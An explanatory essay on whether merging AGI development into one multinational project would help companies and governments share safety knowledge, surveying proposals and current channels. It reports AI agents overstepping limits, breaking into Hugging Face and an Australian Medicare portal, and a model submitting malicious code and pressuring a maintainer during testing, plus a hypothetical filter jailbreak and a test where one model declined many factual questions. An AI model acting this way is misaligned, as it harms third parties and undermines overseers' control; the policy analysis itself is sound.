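# Would a single AGI project make it easier for companies and countries to share safety knowledge?

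## What would be pooled and what would be shared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it. Some researchers and politicians would rather merge that work into one project run by several countries, as European states do with the physics laboratory CERN. One argument for a merger is that companies and governments withhold safety knowledge, meaning what a developer knows about how its systems fail and how to prevent it, because they compete, and that they would share it if they stopped competing.

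Suppose that an AI company guards its chatbot with a filter, a second model that reads every question and blocks those about making pathogens. An engineer there finds a way of phrasing such questions that gets past the filter. Three other companies use similar filters, so the trick probably works on theirs too. The engineer's own team hears about it within the hour, but the other companies learn of it only when the first company tells them, someone publishes it, or they find it themselves. The first company may well delay telling them, because a leaked warning would show attackers what to try, customers might leave, and rivals would get the fix without paying to develop it. Its lawyers may also worry about antitrust law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from working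 together on safety, even if the fear has little basis in law.

If the four companies' staff worked in one organisation, the engineer could warn every team the same afternoon, because the teams would have no customers to lose to one another. Security rules might still forbid it if the other teams weren't cleared to hear about the filter. The governments that pay for the project might learn of the flaw in a quarterly report, or might not learn of it at all. A hospital in a country outside the project, running an older chatbot with a similar filter, would be no better off than before, and perhaps worse off if the project kept the flaw secret.

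### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google Cloud's definition requires the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The flaw in the filter exists under either definition, since developers gather safety knowledge from the systems they already have. But the definition matters to a merger, because if members agree to do only AGI development in the joint project, the companies keep their work on systems that fall short of AGI, along with what they learn from it.

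A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. A single project is one organisation that does all frontier AGI development for its members, who agree not to do it elsewhere. A member is a country or company that belongs to the project, and an outsider is one that does not.

Some safety knowledge is tacit, meaning that it passes between people who work together and nobody can fully write it down. An example is an experienced engineer's sense of which odd result in a training run deserves a second look. Safety knowledge is dual-use if it also helps its recipient build stronger systems or do harm. Organisations that hold dual-use knowledge often rely on compartmentalisation, a secrecy rule that gives workers only the information their task requires.

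Competition can push developers to cut back on safety so that they can release sooner (a race to the bottom), or to show that they are safer than their rivals (a race to the top). The case for merging depends on competition being much closer to a race to the bottom.

### Four kinds of safety knowledge

Felstead lists forms that collaboration between AI companies could take, including testing one another's models, disclosing incidents and near-misses, exchanging alignment methods (ways of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and pooling computing power for safety work. Felstead argues for each on the grounds that it would make everyone safer. A company deciding whether to disclose something also has to consider how much a competitor could do with it apart from becoming safer, which varies a good deal between the main kinds of safety knowledge.

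Test methods are procedures for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous or will misbehave, such as a set of questions or a simulated office in which an AI agent has a chance to cheat. Receiving one gives a competitor little help in building a stronger model, unless the test measures a skill, because a developer can then use it to track progress and train towards a higher score. Letting outsiders test a model is much more sensitive than sharing the procedure. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, points out in an essay on joint AI research that outside testers may need the ability to copy the model, which could damage the owner's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly.

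Incident reports describe what went wrong, how staff noticed and what they did about it. They contain little engineering that a rival lacks, so the harm to the company that files one is mostly to its reputation and legal position. Incident reports also lose their value faster than any other kind of safety knowledge, because a warning has to reach other companies before they make the same mistake. Attackers can use a detailed warning as instructions until the recipients have made their repairs.

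Sharing safeguards, such as filters, monitoring systems and training that teaches a model to refuse, helps a competitor substantially. The recipient saves the cost of development and may be able to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Some safeguards also improve the product. Safety researchers developed training on human feedback to make models follow people's intentions, but it also did much to make chatbots worth selling. This knowledge is dual-use, and nobody could have shared the safety part while keeping back the commercial part.

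Safety research reveals the most when it needs access to a model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), its training data and the details of its design. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the data and design reveal much of how to build the next one. Here too, researchers can share some findings without sharing the access. Chatham House notes that research on interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, may not require the latest models. Researchers can develop a method on an older or openly released system and publish it without giving much away. They still need the newest model to learn whether the method works there, and much of the skill in applying it is probably hard to put in writing.

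If this ordering is right, ending competition for stronger models would most help the sharing of safeguards and research on model internals, because rivals gain the most from seeing those. It would help less with test methods, which developers can already exchange with little loss. The effect on incident reports is less clear, because a merger would remove the fear of losing customers to a competitor, but the project's managers could still be embarrassed in front of governments and the public.

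### What counts as one roof

Most proposals for joint AI work are now associated with the phrase "CERN for AI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed the idea at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and the European Union and Switzerland have since used the analogy for their own projects. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts other scholars' visions into five concepts. To assess them, it proposes Porter's five forces, a business strategy model that examines the pressure an organisation faces from existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers. Opinions differ on the form, function and purpose of a CERN for AI, and RAND reasons that a common set of questions can help to show which concept would deliver the most value and what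 obstacles to coordination each would meet. For a joint safety laboratory, for instance, the suppliers would include the AI companies, which own the models that the laboratory would need to study.

Other attempts to sort the proposals find a similar range. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions that would provide computing power for any large AI project, take over a significant fraction of frontier development, apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, or work only on safety. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, says that supporters of a "CERN for AI" seldom specify which version they mean. The Simon Institute, a think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that label, according to a reply to a reader that the essay's author says was written with the AI model Claude. Even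 "CERN for AGI", a phrase the essay quotes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, refers to coordination on safety research.

For the sharing of safety knowledge, what matters is who stops competing with whom. Four arrangements differ on that point.

| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | One body under one government, with rivals abroad | That country's developers | Every other country, allies included |
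| Coalition project | One body for the coalition, with rivals elsewhere | Allied or like-minded states and their companies | The remaining powers and their companies |
| Project open to all major powers | One body, and nobody else if the agreement holds | The United States, China and other states that sign | States that stay out or fail to qualify |
| Joint safety laboratory | The same companies as before | Governments and companies that fund it or give it access | Everyone else |

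A single national project would end the rivalry between two Californian companies but would not change the rivalry between the United States and China. In the filter example, the engineer's warning would reach every American team but no team abroad.

Proposed coalition projects differ in whether they could include the leading developers. Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of middle powers ("AI bridge powers") could feasibly produce frontier models and needs to do so for its members' sovereignty, economies and security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead has the United States lead a public-private partnership with its allies. The bridge powers would be adding a new developer. An American-led partnership could include some of the leading ones, and only then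 would existing competitors have a new reason to talk to each other. The essay on LessWrong is harsher about European plans, arguing that without a pause elsewhere, a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders. Such a laboratory would have little to tell them about the failures of the newest systems.

Of these arrangements, only a project open to all major powers could end competition at the frontier altogether. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a facility that would centralise the training of frontier models, alongside an agency that would monitor who may accumulate large amounts of computing power.

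The joint safety laboratory is different because it merges research but leaves development with the companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes it as an AI Safety Project with its own engineers and large computing resources, which would get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. It could compare models from several companies, which no company can easily do alone. But it would learn only what the companies chose to share. Chatham House observes that commercial laboratories will want to keep their data, designs and engineering insights private unless the law requires them to share, as safety rules do in aerospace. It adds that even published findings reach others after a delay. In the example, the laboratory would hear about the filter only when the first company chose to report it, which is the problem the merger was meant to solve.

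### Three flows of knowledge

Safety knowledge can pass between colleagues inside a project, as when one team warns another; between the project's members, as when staff send a report to each member country's regulators; and from members to outsiders. Arguments about a merger often shift between these kinds of sharing. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) recounts Marcus's argument that a collaboration on CERN's scale would spread its results around the world, which is a claim about outsiders. The idea that engineers stop hiding things from each other once they have the same employer is about colleagues, and it could be true even of a project that published nothing.

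A project's membership can also be narrower than its name implies. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced AI "gigafactories" with the stated aim of replicating CERN's success. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, had no assured place in them. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

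The joint safety laboratory would help members share knowledge by bringing together researchers from many countries, but Chatham House reports a worry that it would also move safety researchers further from the companies building the newest systems. Those researchers would then miss the tacit knowledge that comes from working alongside the people who train the models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds two more risks, that joint research would spread dual-use technology and that leading companies would do less safety research of their own. Its remedies include dual appointments, so that company researchers also work at the joint body, and careful restrictions on membership. Researchers with dual appointments would carry tacit knowledge in both directions, but membership restrictions would protect knowledge by excluding more countries from it.

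A similar problem arises inside a single project as it grows, because each new member gets access to what the others know and becomes another place from which it can leak. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes this tension in its proposal for a jointly run frontier developer, whose viability would depend on whether it could pursue powerful technology and still control the spread of dangerous systems. Managers who fear leaks tend to compartmentalise work, and then the engineer with the broken filter may need permission to talk to the team down the corridor. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, recommends tiers of security, with strict protection for the most sensitive work and a more open tier for partnerships with industry. This is less restrictive than a uniform secrecy rule, but someone still has to decide which tier a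 newly found flaw belongs to, and that takes time.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion in 2026, describes public disclosure about common practices inside AI development as minimal, so a secretive project would deprive outsiders of less of that information than one might expect. But outsiders could lose some published safety work. Competing developers sometimes publish such work to win the trust of customers and recruits, and a project with no rivals would lack that competitive incentive.

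## How safety knowledge moves between companies and countries now

As of late 2026, competing AI developers share some safety knowledge with each other, governments and outside researchers through about a dozen arrangements, most of them voluntary and less than two years old. A single project would replace the arrangements that connect its members, so how much it would add depends on how well those arrangements work now.

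### Between companies

The engineer who found a way past the filter could now send a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, if the company agreed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three types of information, which the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. The first is flaws in models, including ways to get round their safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control.

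Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. These contractual limits are meant to keep dual-use knowledge from being misused. They probably work better for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than they would for a training method, because a company can't easily check what a rival's researchers do with an idea.

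It is hard to tell how much the agreement has achieved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the usual time between a discovery and a warning, or an example of something a member fixed, and the Forum was assessing its own work. The updates are decent evidence that rivals share some safety knowledge, but they don't show how much the rivals withhold.

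Some of the information shared through the Forum protects its members' business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Preventing this may also help safety, because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, the Forum's director argues in written testimony for a congressional hearing (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so the three companies would have reason to cooperate against it even if they didn't care about safety.

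The Forum's members don't include xAI or any Chinese developer. In February the Forum planned to test sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law.

Companies can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic's researchers found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Anthropic's own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a set of factual tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini attempted more answers and got more of them wrong.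 Each company learned something about its own models that its own tests might have missed, without having to reveal its weights, its training data or an unreleased model. Also in August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms of service, while promising to keep access open for safety tests.

Published research spreads safety knowledge most widely because anyone can read it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month in total. The count ends too early to show whether companies are now publishing more or less safety research. One sign of a decline came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun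 delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The embargo was meant for commercially valuable work, which includes some safety research.

Public accounts of incidents have become more common. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that reached systems outside their test environments. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The rise comes partly from a search through old records, so companies may not be reporting new incidents any faster.

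The accord that Mascellino describes is the newest arrangement between the companies. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) on 29 September 2026. It has four layers:

- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the risk that a model breaks into other systems.
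- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

All four layers send knowledge upwards inside one company. A developer might well learn more about its own failures this way, but a competitor would learn nothing unless somebody published the audits. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't require this. The accord also carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it morally binding.

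The companies' only promise about sharing with each other in the White House accord is to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they had already promised almost everything else in it, but the meetings could matter a good deal if they ease the companies' fear of antitrust law.

On 3 December the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on a timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these milestones requires a company to share incident reports or safeguards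 with another company.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support in the administration. Common reporting rules would at least make incidents comparable across companies. It is still unsettled whether the companies would see each other's reports and what enforcement powers the body would have.

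### From companies to governments

The US federal government learns about new models mainly because companies choose to tell it. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity, and a framework under which companies may submit a model for review up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* notes that an earlier draft proposed mandatory testing over 90 days. The government doesn't have to share what it learns this way. It could warn other developers about a flaw, but it has a reason to be careful, because companies may stop submitting models if their secrets get out.

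California and the European Union have compulsory incident reporting. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

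Even where the law requires companies to report incidents, they generally have to tell only the regulator. GovAI recommends extending this duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and making sure that lessons reach other developers. It also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and the AI companies themselves, despite reporting laws in force in several jurisdictions. If GovAI is right, the existing laws have added little to public knowledge of how frontier systems fail.

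A wider voluntary promise followed in November 2026. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to give early warnings, allow some independent testing of their models, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Early warning across borders is what the filter example needs. But the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

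### Between governments

Several countries now have a public institute that studies and tests advanced AI. Nine of them and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The nine were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's output fairly well, since members mostly share knowledge of how to test AI.

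In the network's joint tests, institutes in different countries run the same procedure on the same model and compare scores. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and small differences in how each had set up the test affected the results. Later exercises covered other languages and then AI agents, including whether an agent would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. This work is useful because two governments can't act on a shared warning if they measure the danger differently. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the first test didn't require a company to give special access or a government to reveal what it had learned in confidence.

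Two members of the network, the American and British institutes, went further in late 2024 by jointly testing a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both companies had agreed to give the institutes access. An institute usually tests an unreleased model on terms the developer has accepted, so what it can tell a third country depends on the developer as well as on its own government. Membership in the network does not by itself entitle Kenya or Canada to see the British institute's confidential results.

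China is not among the network's founding members, so the network does nothing to ease the rivalry that matters most to a project open to all major powers. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, as Stan reports, but they have not yet set it up.

### To outside evaluators

A few private organisations have the deepest access that anyone outside a frontier developer has obtained. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

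OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

These arrangements are voluntary and too new to have produced much. They could still spread tacit knowledge, which the other channels can't, because evaluators pick it up by working beside a company's staff. METR now has people inside two direct competitors. If they see a monitoring method fail at one company, they will know what to look for at the other, although confidentiality terms presumably limit what they may say about where they learned it.

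A company would use the right to redact to protect details that a competitor could exploit. For safeguards, those are often the details that another developer would need to copy the repair. Outsiders might therefore learn from a published report that a problem exists but have to work out the solution themselves. Delay matters more for incident reports, which lose their value sooner.

### How long the news of two incidents took

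In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach date differs from the 18 June given in some reports.

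| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 September to about 19 September | 9 days |

During the first stage, OpenAI's security team had not yet found the breach, so as far as the documents show, the company was not withholding anything. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that this review began partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. More than half of the total delay was therefore a failure of detection. A merger would have shortened that part only if the merged organisation had monitored its agents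 better, or if an earlier warning from another developer had prompted OpenAI to look sooner.

The second stage bears on willingness to share. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and admits it should have passed on preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email it finally sent was five paragraphs long. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. This doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the incident on purpose, but fear of embarrassment or legal trouble would explain a month's silence about as well as thoroughness does, and a company could have either fear even if it had no competitors.

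The last nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard several days later. Although Australia was a founding member of the institute network, its institute learned of the breach from elsewhere in the government, about three months late.

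The public heard about the breach in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* describes the case as one of a series of late disclosures by OpenAI, some delayed because nobody had noticed the behaviour and others because the company chose to wait. The Hugging Face intrusion reportedly went unnoticed for about a week.

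The other incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Some account of the incident seems to have been public by 18 September, since GovAI refers in its brief of that date to an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute published its full analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same month.

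Here the body that ran the test had no customers or product to protect, and the developer and the institute were already working together, yet outsiders did not get a full explanation of the July incident until October. The institute spent part of that time replaying the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did. The comparison with Medicare is imperfect, since a full investigation takes longer than a first notice, but it suggests that careful analysis can take months whether or not a rival is watching, and that the quickest gains may come from sending a short warning before the analysis is done.

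In November 2026 Australia's government announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. The government expects to put the legislation before parliament in 2027. A government review also recommended considering deadlines for reports of misaligned behaviour, and protections for companies that report near misses. In May the Frontier Model Forum had argued for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because hurried reports can be unreliable. That is a fair objection to demanding a complete explanation within days, but companies can send a brief first notice without that analysis. In the Medicare case, the agency confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, and it could have done the same in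 August.

The Forum's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that companies may tell competitors less about a problem if doing so exposes them to a duty to report it to a regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian announcement does not address limits on how the government may use information in companies' incident reports. Without such limits, a law that gets warnings to the government sooner could make companies slower to warn each other.

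## The case for a single project

Supporters of a single AGI project mainly want to avoid a catastrophe. They think that developers racing each other will build something nobody can control, and that one careful project could stop when it needed to. Better sharing of safety knowledge is a smaller part of their case, and their reasons for expecting it are scattered across proposals that differ on who would join and how much the project would keep secret.

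### From MAGIC to a coalition

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, for a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run elsewhere above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. That year, an opinion article in TIME promoted the same plan as the Multilateral AGI Consortium.

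Hausenloy and colleagues argue that unsafe systems win in a competitive market, because connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it both more capable and easier to sell. A body without competitors could go slowly. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk from AI, adds that a worldwide limit on computing power would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful systems without getting drawn into a race.

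The plan would gather leading experts in one organisation and restrict what they could tell each other. Staff would work in compartments, submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. MAGIC would also vet its research before passing it to other researchers, including those in countries that had signed the treaty. This vetting is justified because the same method can make AI both safer and more dangerous. Suppose MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model that is easier to inspect. Anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them much stronger. Vetting can delay the release of such knowledge but can't make it harmless.

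Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a more flexible but somewhat less secure version. Under their proposal, many countries could join the ban on outside development, but only a few would take part in the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up developing frontier AI and still learn little about what the facility had found.

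Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, addresses sharing more directly in a plan written around the end of 2024. Companies keep secrets partly for security and partly to stay ahead of each other. As a result, the best cybersecurity engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Brundage compares this to a world where the law or mutual distrust stops people from teaming up, so one person has to construct each building without enough time or all the necessary skills.

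Brundage proposes a small coalition of companies and countries that grows over time. The members would first design secure chips and data centres, because anything they combined would be a target for theft. They would then pool their safety research, and only after that their work on capabilities. In the safety stage, they would attack one another's models to look for weaknesses and agree on a single policy for when to scale up. They would also let outside scientists study the internals of the newest models, on site or through purpose-built interfaces.

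Under this order, the companies would exchange some of their most sensitive safety knowledge while they still had competing products. If that went well, it would suggest that they didn't need a full merger to share. Brundage expects the joint safety work to create some pressure to merge, because it would show which designs and teams could cope with the next stage. To get started, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Companies could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed.

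Brundage also worries much more than MAGIC's designers about too much secrecy. The project has to keep its model weights secret, but hiding everything else would cut it off from useful criticism and could convince other countries that it was racing them. Brundage would still try dividing the project's algorithmic secrets among its staff, so that one leaker couldn't take them all. If these divisions made it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, the project might have to drop them and rely on its lead in computing power.

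In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose a treaty that would merge only the most dangerous work. It would leave low-risk AI alone and license higher-risk AI under common safety standards. Very high-risk AI would be legal only inside an international joint laboratory, and AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be illegal until adequate safeguards existed. The laboratory would develop frontier systems itself, unlike a joint safety laboratory, which would leave that to companies. Companies would still compete on less risky AI and might withhold safety knowledge about it, although common licensing standards could spread test methods among them.

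In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a later CIGI paper, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss how such a laboratory would run. They compare it with an "AGI Manhattan Project" inside one country and use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as a model for its operation. They also consider how to protect proprietary research and prevent leaks.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

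The most concrete of these designs is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for it. MacAskill defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The design's main aims are to give the project at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

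Five of the nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the chip industry depends on them. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder. He would invite China later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would instead have the United States and China, the two main rivals, jointly back the world's best AI laboratory from the beginning.

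Votes in MacAskill's project would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would get a share of the profits but no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which values and limits to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), though the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

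The list of major decisions doesn't include publishing safety research, circulating incident reports or warning an outside company about a flaw. On a plain reading, the United States could approve or block any of these by itself. This might make warnings faster, because they wouldn't need a supermajority during an emergency. But what Canada or Japan learned would depend on the US government. The list does include handing the project's intellectual property to a private company, so sharing a complete safeguard with an outsider could be slower than sharing a warning.

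Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty would allow some by permit. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and could verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and companies could keep competing below it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The larger runs are meant to put the project far enough ahead that it can slow down.

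Several rules would protect the other founders against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

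Countries that stayed out would be in good standing if they didn't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, part of the equity, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that broke the rules from AI-related trade.

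MacAskill makes no separate argument about sharing safety knowledge, but the provisions would affect it in fairly predictable ways:

| Provision | How it could move safety knowledge | How it could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits follow investment | Members gain from a safeguard whichever team invents it | Companies without a stake are still competitors |
| Founders include the Five Eyes | Existing channels could carry sensitive reports early on | China and most other countries start outside |
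| Companies develop AGI under contract | One contractor's teams could share freely | Two contractors might compete for the next contract |
| Permits for large training runs | The project learns what its members are training elsewhere | The treaty doesn't require it to pass this on |
| Divided weights | Founders can ask for safety evidence before they consent to unlock a model | No founder can study the model alone |
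| Model access for countries in good standing | Their researchers can test a released model from outside | They have no right to incident reports or model internals |

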